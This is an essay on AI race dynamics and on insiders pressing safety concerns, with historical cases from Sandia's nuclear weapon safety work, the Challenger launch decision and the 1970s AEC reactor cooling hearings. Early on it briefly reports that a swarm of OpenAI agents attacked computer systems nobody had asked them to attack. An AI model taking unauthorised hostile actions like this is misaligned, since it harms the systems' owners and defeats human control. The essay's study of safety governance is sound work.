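Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the case for building AI carefully in two essays in the autumn of 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that not building it would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless, and that Anthropic had sought a middle way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he added that the danger depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models, and is not simply a matter of chance. He believes that a company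 that does these things well can make the whole industry safer than it would be without that company.

He calls the mechanism a "race to the top", which he distinguishes from hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Anthropic publishes safety methods that competitors can copy. Its responsible practices also attract staff, which puts pressure on competitors to match them. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have said this. In the model, the spread of such practices lowers the risk whichever company leads. He admits that the method works better for the leading company and that being ahead "also accelerates the field", an effect the model represents as a.

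Amodei's case against a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, still depends partly on a race to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. China is certainly a rival, and he thinks AI would be more dangerous in its government's hands, but it is less clear that China is close behind. In January 2026, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, he wrote that China was several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period would probably fall within those years. If so, the United States has some room to slow down. He opposes giving that lead away, and wants to keep export controls on chips while seeking an agreement with China on safety.

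OpenAI and Google are much closer to Anthropic, but it is harder to show that they are much more dangerous. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei treated the incident as a warning to the whole industry, because similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's proposal to slow down. The race premise is weaker for AI than it first appears, because the rival that Amodei considers most dangerous may be years behind, and the closest rivals may be only slightly less careful than Anthropic, if at all.

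Karpf also objects that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what is profitable for companies to build. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei wrote, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company has more power than anyone else to set the pace, though it can still fear being overtaken.

Amodei argues for slowing down because he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability, if spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the danger. If so, a company that brings those levels a year closer may increase the danger just as much. He believes a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were so weak that researchers could learn little from them about controlling stronger ones. On that view, early acceleration mostly brought forward the period in which useful safety research was possible,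 whereas acceleration now shortens it. Acceleration has also left governments less time to prepare.

The benefit of a careful company being in the lead depends on how much safer careful development is. Amodei says that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. If Rogero is right that no company is on course to make superhuman AI safe, the careful builder might carry a 28% risk and the careless builder a 30% risk. Raising the careful builder's chance of leading by 5 percentage points would then reduce the overall risk by only 0.1 percentage points.

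### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team, and left in the summer of 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) still describes Amodei as deeply concerned for the world, but is no longer confident that the world is better off because Anthropic exists. He thinks the company has sped up the race by advancing the frontier, pressuring OpenAI and Google, and helping Chinese developers, who train their models on the outputs of Anthropic's models.

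He traces this to the race premise. If Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, there is an altruistic case for keeping it ahead, and the same case can excuse weakening a safety policy that might make it lose the lead. He describes a gradual change in strategy. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, later planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. It also removed a commitment to pause its capabilities work unilaterally under certain conditions.

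Zarkesh worries that the company now has a reason to think badly of its rivals, because the more it trusts them, the harder it is to justify its own speed on grounds of safety. Employees feel this personally, since thinking better of a competitor may mean accepting that their own work has done harm. Zarkesh did not realize how motivated his own reasoning was until he had left. The model uses an estimate of how much more dangerous the careless builder would be, and the people who make that estimate do work that depends on it being high.

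The letter does not measure how much Anthropic accelerated the field, and someone who has resigned may also want to believe that resigning was right. Zarkesh credits the company for its safety research, its work on regulation and several costly decisions, including a delay to its next large training run. Those decisions are evidence that fear of rivals does not always prevail. Still, the bias he describes would be hard for an insider to notice, and Groves's handling of the news about Germany shows that a builder can benefit from belief in a rival that is no longer competing.

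A pessimistic view of competitors may also obstruct an agreement to slow down. Zarkesh praises OpenAI for publishing figures on how well its models predict text, which companies usually guard closely. The figures are a rough measure of how fast the models are improving, and he sees publishing them as a step towards a common speed limit. He concedes that the measure is a poor guide to how much harm a model could do, and that OpenAI may favour a limit that suits its own position. Any limit will leave room for judgement, so each company will need some confidence that the others are following its spirit. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) reports that he also argues Anthropic's example may have little effect on competitors without such trust. Amodei's experience with recruits suggests that competition alone can spread a good example,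 but competitors are more likely to copy a practice that attracts staff than one that would make them lose the lead.

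## Improving a design and stopping a launch: what engineers inside could do

Whichever builder leads a race, an insider can do little good without some power over what it builds and releases. Changing what an organisation builds (premise 3) and being heeded when it matters (premise 4) require different kinds of power. An engineer with influence over a design can propose a safer part, test it and persuade colleagues to use it. If the engineer loses the argument, they can try again next year. An engineer with the authority to stop an operation can keep a weapon off an aircraft or a rocket on its pad even when others want to go ahead.

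Sandia National Laboratories designs most of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. Its engineers greatly improved the protection of new weapons against accidental detonation, but they took more than fifteen years to get one dangerous older missile off alert. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, failed to fix a faulty joint in the months they had, and failed to stop the launch of Challenger in the one evening they had to do so.

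### The limits of 1968

A nuclear weapon has a plutonium core surrounded by ordinary high explosive. The detonators must set off the explosive with precise timing to squeeze the core evenly and produce a nuclear explosion. A crash might set off the explosive at a single point, or stray electricity might fire the detonators as they would fire in war.

Crews kept the nuclear material out of early bombs until shortly before use, so there was no danger of a nuclear explosion when a bomber carrying one crashed near Albuquerque in 1950. But crews would not have had time to assemble a bomb after a surprise attack, so designers began to build weapons that were always ready. Plummer and Greenwood (1998), in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, count 32 accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. In January 1966 a B-52 bomber collided with a tanker over Palomares,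 Spain, and the conventional explosive in two of its four bombs went off when they hit the ground. Two years later another B-52 crashed near Thule, Greenland, and burned with four bombs aboard. Both accidents scattered plutonium, but neither caused a nuclear explosion.

In March and April 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that linked the Pentagon with the weapons laboratories, set numerical limits on the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion, which the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) reprints. If a warhead's explosive went off at any one point, the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT could not exceed one in a million. The nuclear design itself had to meet this requirement, called one-point safety, without a separate safety device. The chance that faulty components would set off a warhead too early could not exceed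 one in a billion over the warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million for each accident, such as a fire or crash.

*The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) explains where the one-in-a-billion limit came from. Stevens ran Sandia's nuclear safety department, so this is a participant's account. Earlier requirements had allowed one chance in a million without saying whether this meant per weapon, per year or per accident. If it meant per weapon, a country with 10,000 weapons was accepting a risk of about one in a hundred, which no politician could defend. At one in a billion per weapon, the national risk falls to one in 100,000.

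Stevens dates these discussions to 1967, before the crash at Thule, and lists four Sandia employees whom Walske consulted. One was Tom Brumleve, who had written a memo called "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety". In it he pointed out that far more of Sandia's staff worked on whether weapons would go off when wanted than on whether they would go off by accident. Stevens thought the memo unfair and likely to help Sandia's critics. The laboratory recalled it and kept a single copy on file. Brumleve's manager refused to approve a longer version for publication. But in February 1968 a vice president, Jack Howard, called what Stevens believes was Sandia's first management review of nuclear safety, and included Brumleve. That summer Howard raised nuclear safety to a department of its own.

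### Keeping stray electricity from the detonators

Engineers relied on guesses about how older weapons would behave in a fire. They assumed that solder would melt and break the circuits, or that a short circuit would turn the weapon into a dud. Plummer and Greenwood describe this as expecting the accident to make its own safety device. But melted solder can reconnect wires, and a charred circuit board can conduct electricity. Most safety switches also ran on the aircraft's ordinary 28-volt supply, which could easily reach them through damaged wiring.

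Stevens's new department had about six specialists and two years' funding. As he understood the bargain, it would either make weapons safer by orders of magnitude or disband. A related project tried to design a bomb that would survive almost any crash, but the strong case added several inches to its diameter, which the Air Force was unlikely to accept. The same project produced a switch that responded only to a coded train of electrical pulses. By 1972 Sandia had developed a complete system around such switches:

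1. A barrier surrounds the parts needed to fire the weapon. The space inside it is the exclusion region. If no energy could cross the barrier, the weapon could not detonate, but it would also be useless in war.
2. Two switches called strong links cover the openings in the barrier. They are rugged mechanical devices that stay shut through shock, fire and electrical faults.
3. One strong link opens the path only after an operator sends a particular pattern, often of 24 pulses. The other needs evidence that the weapon is following its proper flight path. A typical strong link locks if it receives a wrong pattern, so random signals cannot keep trying combinations.
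4. In a very hot fire, even the barrier and strong links will eventually fail. The weapon therefore has a weak link, a part it cannot fire without, which fails first. This is often a capacitor made of materials that melt at a fairly low temperature.

The House Armed Services Committee's report says that tests give confidence that one strong link will fail less than once in a thousand accidents. If two links fail independently, both would fail in less than one accident in a million, which meets Walske's limit. But if one accident in 100,000 produced a fire or impact that defeated both links together, the total risk would be about eleven times the limit. Designers therefore use two different mechanisms where they can. In the first generation, however, the weak link was not always close to the strong links, so a local hot spot could damage a strong link before the capacitor melted.

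### Peurifoy and the old weapons

Bob Peurifoy spent 39 years at Sandia and retired as a vice president. He was the manager who had declined to publish Brumleve's longer paper because he thought it did not support its conclusions, but he had also suggested switches that needed a unique signal. When he became director of weapon development in September 1973, he could require the new system in new designs. It entered service in 1977 with a version of the B61 bomb, but he had no control over the thousands of weapons already in military hands.

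Peurifoy proposed fitting the new system to older bombs carried by aircraft, and Glenn Fowler, his vice president, agreed. In February 1974 they presented the plan to Sandia's senior managers. Stevens reports that reactions ranged from indifference to open opposition. Two other vice presidents argued that a retrofit would imply that Sandia had made mistakes, that new weapons would replace the old ones anyway, and that the money would be better spent on research. In April the general in charge of the government's weapons programme listened without committing himself. Fowler and Peurifoy then decided to put their concerns on record.

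Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* (1985) reproduces the letter that Fowler signed in November 1974. He explained that designers had expected most of these weapons to spend long periods in storage, but the Air Force had begun keeping many on alert in the early 1960s. He attached a record of electrical faults since 1961, some of which had moved the switches that armed the bombs. He asked the government to retire or refit seven types of weapon over the next decade and to replace four others. In the meantime, he wanted it to tell the secretary of defence about the risk and to keep the weapons on alert only for missions that national security absolutely required.

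The letter angered Don Cotter, a former Sandia engineer who had become the Pentagon's senior adviser on atomic weapons. Stevens describes the response as mostly delay, disguised as detailed safety studies. Stan Spray, who led the tests at Sandia, showed visitors burnt circuit boards and crushed components to prove that old weapons behaved unpredictably. By mid-1985 the staff had given about 245 such briefings.

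In March 1979 the Pentagon agreed to modify several weapons but decided to put modern safety features in new weapons first. It deferred changes to the W69, the warhead of a short-range missile called SRAM-A, until further studies were complete. Bombers on runway alert carried this missile, and a fire during engine start might scatter its plutonium or cause a nuclear explosion. In 1980 Sandia's president told Congress that the budget omitted money he had requested for the retrofits. Work on the first bomb slipped by a year, and the government did not begin modifying weapons until 1984, eleven years after engineers had found a way to do it.

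Peurifoy kept looking for people with more power. He helped recruit Gordon Moe, a former Sandia engineer and White House adviser, to lead a government review in 1988. Moe's panel called the danger of an accident unacceptably high. In 1989 Senator John Glenn visited Sandia, heard Peurifoy's case and took it to the secretary of energy. Peurifoy also spoke to the *Washington Post*, which published articles on the problem in spring 1990. That June the secretary of defence, Dick Cheney, took SRAM-A off alert.

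In December 1990 a panel of three physicists led by Sidney Drell largely vindicated the Sandia engineers. Only about half the stockpile had the new electrical safety system, and the panel called for fitting it to every weapon in a report published by the House Armed Services Committee. The panel also recommended creating teams of experts who would look for flaws and could take disputes directly to the secretaries of defence and energy. It objected that the existing review groups were mostly officers and civilians working for the military service that wanted the weapon, so raising a problem could harm their careers.

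### Insiders, accidents and Congress

Insiders developed the new electrical system, using principles that came from Sandia. Outsiders, who lacked access to secret designs and test weapons, could hardly have developed it. Sandia Lab News (2013) reported that a factory had built its thousandth strong link for the W76-1, a warhead then in production.

Accidents did more to end the most dangerous routine, flying bombers with nuclear weapons on board. The Air Force cut back these flights after Palomares and ended them after Thule, though they were also expensive and missiles had made them less important. Palomares also led to an official committee on weapon safety, whose recommendations were on the agenda at Howard's 1968 review. Thule probably made Walske's limits seem more urgent, but he and the laboratories had already started work on them.

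Congress and the press seem to have decided the fate of SRAM-A. Peurifoy's evidence had hardly changed, but a senator now supported it and newspaper readers knew about it. The Cold War was also ending, which made it easier to give up a weapon. The Drell panel's report cannot have caused Cheney's decision, because it came six months later. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* says that retirements later resolved many of the panel's concerns. Plummer and Greenwood found in 1998 that the oldest weapons still in service lacked the new kind of strong link.

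The old weapons' record could not show that they met Walske's limit, although critics of the campaign could point out that no accident had caused a nuclear explosion. The Livermore physicist Kidder, in *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, called the weapons' nuclear safety record perfect over 45 years. But if each of the 32 accidents had carried a 1% chance of a nuclear explosion, ten thousand times Walske's limit, the chance of getting through all of them without one would still have been 0.99 to the power of 32, or about 72%. For the same reason, nobody knows whether the new system has prevented a disaster.

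Peurifoy was probably hard to replace. The vice presidents who opposed him were Sandia experts too, and another director might well have agreed with them. Spray and Moe both said later that nothing would have changed without him, though they were his allies. His patience also prolonged the risk, because the missile stayed on alert while he worked through official channels. He later told the journalist Eric Schlosser that he regretted not having been braver.

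Insiders had less success when safety reduced a weapon's performance. A less sensitive explosive is much harder to set off in a crash than the ordinary kind, but has only about two thirds of the energy per pound. In 1983 the government chose the ordinary explosive for the warhead of the Trident II submarine missile. According to the Drell panel, the safer explosive would have meant a somewhat smaller yield, about 10% less range, or seven warheads per missile instead of eight.

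### The O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In June, a presidential commission led by former secretary of state William Rogers reported that hot gas had escaped through a joint in the right-hand booster rocket.

Each joint had two rubber O-rings, about a quarter of an inch thick. At ignition the pressure bent the metal walls slightly apart, and the rings had to move into the widening gap within a fraction of a second. Cold made the rubber slower to spring back. In Thiokol's tests, a compressed ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal as the gap opened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

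Engineers found damage to an O-ring after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its joints at 53°F, the coldest yet, and hot gas got past the first ring in two joints. After another flight that spring, the engineers found a first ring burnt through and the second ring damaged. NASA responded with a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every later flight.

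On 31 July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who specialised in the seals, wrote to Robert Lund, the company's vice president for engineering. He warned of "a catastrophe of the highest order", with loss of life, and asked for a team to work on the joint as its first priority. Thiokol formed one in August, but its members struggled to get staff and parts. One began an October memo with "HELP!" Meanwhile NASA, which hoped to reach 24 flights a year, kept launching.

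### The evening of 27 January

The night before the launch, forecasters expected temperatures well below freezing. Thiokol's engineers in Utah held a teleconference with NASA managers in Alabama and Florida. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnie Thompson explained the danger, and Lund recommended not launching until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer. Thiokol expected them to be about 20 degrees colder than that.

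The engineers were more certain than their evidence justified. They had chosen 53°F as the minimum launch temperature because it was the coldest in their flight record, but gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and asked whether the company wanted him to wait until April. George Hardy, another NASA manager, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it.

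Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Boisjoly and Thompson argued their case again. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers approved the launch without polling the engineers. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval, so one of the managers in Utah signed it instead. The NASA officials with the final say did not know that Thiokol had objected.

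Hardy's remark implies that Thiokol could have stopped the launch by standing firm. But that power belonged to the company, and its engineers could only advise those in charge. McDonald's refusal to sign had no effect because someone else could sign instead, which makes it a clear case of the replacement problem.

The engineers had stronger evidence than they showed. They discussed flights with damaged rings but did not compare them with all the undamaged ones. The Rogers Commission made that comparison and found damage on all four flights with joints at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300. A chart of every flight might have changed the argument, although none of the data came from a launch as cold as the one NASA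 was planning.

### Normalisation of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA and Thiokol had gradually come to see damage to the O-rings as normal. She disagreed with the many people who had concluded that managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. The original design allowed for no O-ring damage, but when some appeared, engineers studied it, found a reason to think the joint would still hold, and recorded it as an acceptable risk. That decision then became a precedent for the next, slightly worse case. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. People followed the rules at each step, and Thiokol's engineers, including Boisjoly, had accepted earlier flights.

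Her account fits the history of the joint, and the Rogers Commission had already noted that both organisations responded to damage by raising the amount they would accept. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 also supports her account. Insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and fatally damaged the shuttle's wing, after years in which managers had come to treat such strikes as a routine maintenance issue.

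But the theory is less convincing about the final evening. Boisjoly had stopped seeing the damage as normal at least six months earlier, and the engineers clearly said that it wasn't. Lund told the Commission that Thiokol usually had to prove a booster was ready to fly, but this time NASA seemed to want proof that it would fail. If so, the managers departed from their own routine, and habit does not fully excuse them. Vaughan replies in effect that they were demanding the hard numbers NASA always demanded. That may explain why the engineers did not persuade them, but managers who cannot tell whether a rocket is safe can still postpone the launch until the weather is warmer.

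### What separated the two cases

The engineers at Sandia had no overnight deadline, so Spray could burn more circuit boards and Peurifoy could wait for a more receptive audience. Boisjoly had about six months to get the joint redesigned, and then a few hours to stop the launch. Having more time helps an insider build a case, but other people have to live with the danger in the meantime.

Sandia's engineers also had Walske's limits. As the Drell panel said, nobody could prove that a bomb met a one-in-a-million standard in every possible accident, but the limits gave the engineers an agreed reason to call the older weapons inadequate. The shuttle had no agreed minimum temperature for its joints, so the figure of 53°F looked arbitrary. The Drell panel also wanted the burden of proof in any dispute to fall on those who said a weapon was safe. Under that rule, doubts about the cold would have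 been enough to stop the Challenger launch.

Both groups of engineers needed backing from someone more senior. Howard protected the new safety department and Fowler signed the letter, but neither could persuade the Pentagon, and SRAM-A stayed on alert until a senator and two cabinet secretaries took an interest. Lund supported Boisjoly at the start of the evening but gave way under pressure from his superior.

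The expense and delay a remedy would cause probably mattered most. Walske expected his limits to add no time or expense to new weapons, and the Drell panel called the electrical system relatively simple and cheap. Refitting old weapons competed with building new ones for money and factory space, and it stalled. Properly repairing the shuttle's joint might have grounded the fleet. NASA made that repair only after the disaster, when the shuttles did not fly for 32 months. Thiokol demoted McDonald after he testified, but he led the company's redesign after members of Congress intervened on his behalf.

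Two cases cannot show which of these differences was decisive. In about 1990 the government quickly modified some nuclear artillery shells after the laboratories raised an urgent concern, so the same institutions could act fast when they accepted the evidence. Even so, an insider's success with cheap improvements is poor evidence that the organisation will accept an expensive delay.

### Engineers who could say no

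Sandia's staff did sometimes share in a veto. In 1977 the Pentagon wanted to roughly quadruple the amount of plutonium in weapons that it could store together. This meant changing the safety manual, which required the agreement of the Department of Energy, and the department needed its laboratories' consent. Stevens led the process by which the department refused. He was no more persuasive than Peurifoy, but this time the Pentagon could not proceed without a signature from his side. The laboratories insisted on a separate study of each site, and in 1981 the Departments of Defense and Energy began a joint analysis.

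Safety assessors can be independent and still lack that power. Sandia National Laboratories funds and manages its assessors separately, so a project leader cannot cut their funding. But Plummer and Greenwood explain that the assessors list the ways in which a weapon departs from safety principles without rating it acceptable or unacceptable, and other people decide what to do about the list.

The US Navy's reactor programme went further. Its founder, Admiral Hyman Rickover, held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, so he controlled both the design of the reactors and the rules for running them. In September 1954 a small steam pipe burst during dockside tests of Nautilus, the first nuclear submarine. The builders had installed ordinary welded pipe where the design required seamless pipe. Rickover had them replace all the suspect piping, and Nautilus did not go to sea until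 January 1955. Nobody had to persuade him to accept the delay, because he was responsible for both the schedule and the safety of the reactor.

The programme later accumulated more than 5,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The board that investigated the loss of Columbia recommended the programme to NASA as an example, partly because its managers insisted on hearing minority opinions. Rickover's power depended on unusual support in Congress, and another admiral might have used that power badly. When Rickover retired in 1982, President Reagan issued an order that preserved the office's powers and gave its director an eight-year term, which makes it harder to remove a director for causing delays. An AI company could copy such arrangements even though its products differ greatly from reactors.

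In April 1963 the American nuclear submarine Thresher sank with 129 people aboard, probably after a pipe failure let in water and led to a reactor shutdown. The Navy responded with a safety programme called SUBSAFE. It bars a submarine from diving to its full depth until officials outside the project's management have certified the parts that keep water out and allow it to surface. Sixteen American submarines sank outside combat in the half-century before SUBSAFE. Only one has sunk since, the Scorpion in 1968, and the Navy had postponed the work needed to certify it.

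## Opposition from outside: American nuclear power in the 1970s

Civilian nuclear power in the United States had no equivalent of Rickover. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) could refuse to license a reactor, but Congress had also told it to promote nuclear power, and until 1975 the same five commissioners did both jobs. In the early 1970s opponents challenged the AEC in public with help from engineers in its own laboratories, and a few insiders later resigned to join them.

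### A safety system nobody had tested at full size

A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fragments of split atoms are radioactive. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, this heat alone can melt the fuel. The emergency core cooling system has to cover the fuel with water again within about a minute. In small early reactors, engineers expected the containment building to hold in the radioactivity even if the core melted. In 1967 an AEC task force concluded that the building might fail to do this in the larger reactors then on order. The public's safety therefore depended on emergency cooling, which engineers had designed mainly with simplified computer models.

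In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on an electrically heated model core nine inches long, compared with twelve feet in a power reactor. According to a history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's regulatory work, about 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The model was too unlike a real reactor to show that real systems would fail. But the computer programs had not predicted the result, and the AEC used similar programs to judge whether reactors were safe.

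The AEC tried to keep the tests quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. In June 1971 it issued interim criteria for emergency cooling. One required calculations showing that the cladding, the thin zirconium-alloy tubes that hold the uranium fuel, would stay below 2,300°F in an accident. Cladding normally runs at about 600°F. That month the AEC stopped paying for experiments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, where fuel rods had swelled and burst at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the 2,300°F limit. William Cottrell, who ran safety research at Oak Ridge, protested that nobody really knew what would happen in a core that lost its coolant.

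### The hearings of 1972 and 1973

The Union of Concerned Scientists, founded at MIT in 1969, was contesting the licence for a reactor near Boston. Its main experts on emergency cooling were Henry Kendall, an MIT physicist, and Daniel Ford, who was in his twenties and had a degree in economics. They heard about the Idaho tests from a citizens' group in Chicago, and in July 1971 they published a report that made the national television news.

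*Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a sympathetic account written in 1974, describes their visit to Oak Ridge that November. They were surprised to find that the safety staff shared their doubts. Kendall had used the laboratory's data to calculate that about 85% of the fuel rods might swell enough to block most of the cooling-water channel. Donald Trauger, an associate director of the laboratory, told the AEC that Kendall was using the data properly, within the limits of its accuracy.

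In December a licensing board told the AEC that it had serious questions about the interim criteria. To avoid repeating the argument for every reactor, the AEC opened a national hearing in January 1972. The parties were the AEC's regulatory staff, the four reactor manufacturers, eighteen utilities and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups (Ford and Kendall, 1974). The Union of Concerned Scientists did the coalition's technical work. AEC employees sat as judges, and the coalition had no power to subpoena witnesses or documents. The hearing took 135 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript.

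The coalition's lawyer, Myron Cherry, threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act, and the AEC released many staff memos. In one, written just before the interim criteria came out, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, who assessed cooling systems for the AEC, warned that nobody could predict the systems' performance well enough to license reactors on that basis. Other documents reached Cherry in unmarked envelopes. The Oak Ridge metallurgist P. L. Rittenhouse submitted bland written testimony, but under questioning he read out the names of 28 colleagues who he said shared his concerns. Norman Lauben, a member of the task force that wrote the criteria, admitted he could not support all of the official testimony. The task force's chairman disagreed with Lauben but conceded that Lauben understood the point better than he did.

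Milton Shaw, who had trained under Rickover, directed the AEC's reactor development and controlled its safety research. He defended the criteria, but when Ford asked which documents he had consulted for his written testimony, Shaw could not recall any. He was more interested in the breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses. The journalist Robert Gillette reported in *Science* that from 1965 to 1968 the AEC had diverted or left unspent $12 million that Congress provided for reactor safety research. Curtis Haire, a safety manager at the Idaho site, testified that Shaw's office cut discussion of safety from the site's reports to avoid questions from the public. Shaw accepted the word "censoring" but said he was only removing speculation.

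Kendall withstood nearly two weeks of cross-examination. When a lawyer for the manufacturer Westinghouse asked whether he and Ford thought they knew more than everyone else, Kendall replied that the Oak Ridge staff knew far more about reactors than he did. He said the trouble was "that they are not heard", whereas he could speak freely.

Several insiders lost their positions. The AEC moved Rosen to an advisory job as the hearing began, and Colmar asked for a transfer. Haire's employer removed him from his post after he testified but denied punishing him. At Oak Ridge, the director protected staff Shaw disliked by moving them to parts of the laboratory Shaw did not control.

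### The final rule

The commissioners issued the final rule on 28 December 1973. It lowered the limit on the calculated cladding temperature from 2,300°F to 2,200°F and allowed no more than 17% of the cladding's thickness to react with steam. *The History of LOCA Embrittlement Criteria* (Hache and Chung, 2001) traces both limits mainly to experiments at Oak Ridge.

Researchers there heated cladding in steam, plunged it into water, and crushed rings cut from the tubes. Hot steam turns the surface of the metal into a brittle oxide. They found that a ring would still bend if enough sound metal remained under the oxide, but only if the temperature had not exceeded 2,200°F. Six samples that spent two minutes at 2,400°F snapped, even though the layer that should have been tough still made up more than 65% of their thickness. At that temperature, oxygen had soaked into the metal and hardened it.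 Brittle cladding might shatter when emergency water hit it, and the fuel could then collapse into a heap that water could not cool. The commissioners therefore needed to limit temperature as well as oxidation.

Opponents had wanted much more, and Kendall called the changes largely cosmetic. In the autumn of 1972, during the hearing, the AEC had told its licensing boards to ignore the issue and go ahead with seventeen new plants. In 1975 a federal appeals court upheld the AEC's refusal to shut down twenty plants or reduce their power, as Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975) records. The AEC's own expert advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, took a position between the two sides. In its *Report on Acceptance Criteria for Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1973), the committee called the new criteria an improvement but asked for significantly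 better cooling systems in reactors whose owners had applied for construction permits since January 1972.

The change in who controlled safety research may have mattered more than the new limits. In May 1973 Dixy Lee Ray, the AEC's new chair, took research on ordinary reactors away from Shaw, and he resigned within weeks. Senator Howard Baker of Tennessee had proposed this a year earlier after consulting people at Oak Ridge. Funding for experiments increased, and in late 1978 researchers in Idaho began testing large leaks in a small working reactor. The cladding stayed cooler than the computer programs had predicted, and in 1988 the NRC allowed utilities to use less pessimistic calculations. Kendall and Ford had been right that the AEC lacked evidence for its confidence, but the cooling systems proved better than the two men had feared.

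Engineers still argue about the 1973 limits. Hache and Chung concluded that the 17% limit does not keep cladding tough if it has absorbed a lot of hydrogen, an effect experts apparently had not appreciated in 1973. *Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis Evolution Toward Fuel Fragmentation* (Armstrong, Pacheco Duarte and colleagues, 2026) returned to the subject because American utilities want to get more energy from each load of fuel. It notes that the commissioners also kept a general requirement that the core remain coolable, to guard against failures nobody had foreseen.

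### Weinberg's removal

Alvin Weinberg, the director who protected his staff at Oak Ridge, had done early work that became the basis for the pressurised water reactors many utilities were buying. James Schlesinger, the AEC's chairman, had asked him to tell his staff to testify honestly even if they contradicted the criteria. In February 1972 Weinberg wrote to him that they would. He added that he distrusted elaborate calculations that nobody had checked with full-scale experiments, and complained that the AEC had not properly involved the laboratories in writing the criteria.

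Late that year Weinberg learned he would lose his post. Roberto and Nestor (2014) write in *Alvin M. Weinberg* that his concerns about safety had increasingly brought him into conflict with the AEC and with Chet Holifield, the congressman who chaired its oversight committee. Weinberg recalled in his 1994 memoir that Holifield had told him that if he was worried about reactor safety, it might be time to leave nuclear energy.

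Weinberg gave other reasons for his removal in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *A visit with Alvin Weinberg* (1995). He had favoured a reactor fuelled with molten salt, partly because he thought it safer, while Shaw was determined to build a different kind of breeder. Holifield was also furious that Weinberg had worked with Baker and another senator on a plan to turn Oak Ridge into a national environmental laboratory. Weinberg thought he had left at an appropriate time, after 26 years as a director. Safety was therefore only one of his disagreements with the people who removed him, though it was also part of the dispute about the breeder. He had been able to protect his staff for a while because of his reputation, but he still lost his job.

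### Four resignations

Three engineers who left General Electric's nuclear division in San Jose on 2 February 1976 called in the press, whereas Rotblat had to keep quiet about his reasons when he left Los Alamos. TIME's *The San Jose Three* describes Gregory Minor, Richard Hubbard and Dale Bridenbaugh as middle managers who had spent most of their careers on nuclear power. Minor had been responsible for designing safety and control systems, Hubbard had designed control rooms, and Bridenbaugh had headed an industry group that reviewed equipment for containing radiation.

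In his resignation letter, Minor (1976) wrote that nobody could prevent major accidents or sabotage, and that the growth of nuclear power would use up the uranium supply and force the industry to rely on plutonium. The three planned to work full time for a California referendum that would restrict new reactors. They said they had told their superiors about their doubts, but a company spokesman told TIME that they had never raised any broad concern with management.

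Robert Pollard resigned from the NRC at about the same time. He had managed safety reviews of several plants, including Indian Point, north of New York City, and he accused the agency of licensing reactors while leaving known safety problems unsolved. He made his case on national television and went to work for the Union of Concerned Scientists. In *Sen. Pastore's Dramatic Finale*, Nader looked forward to the 18 February hearing, where all four men were due to testify before Congress.

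The engineers achieved little at first. Californians rejected the referendum by about two to one, and the second reactor at Indian Point, which Pollard had thought especially dangerous, ran until 2020. But shortly before the vote, California's legislature passed a milder law that barred new reactors until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. No utility has started building a reactor in the state since. Legislators wanted to head off the referendum, so its supporters deserve some of the credit, but nobody can separate the engineers' contribution from that of other campaigners.

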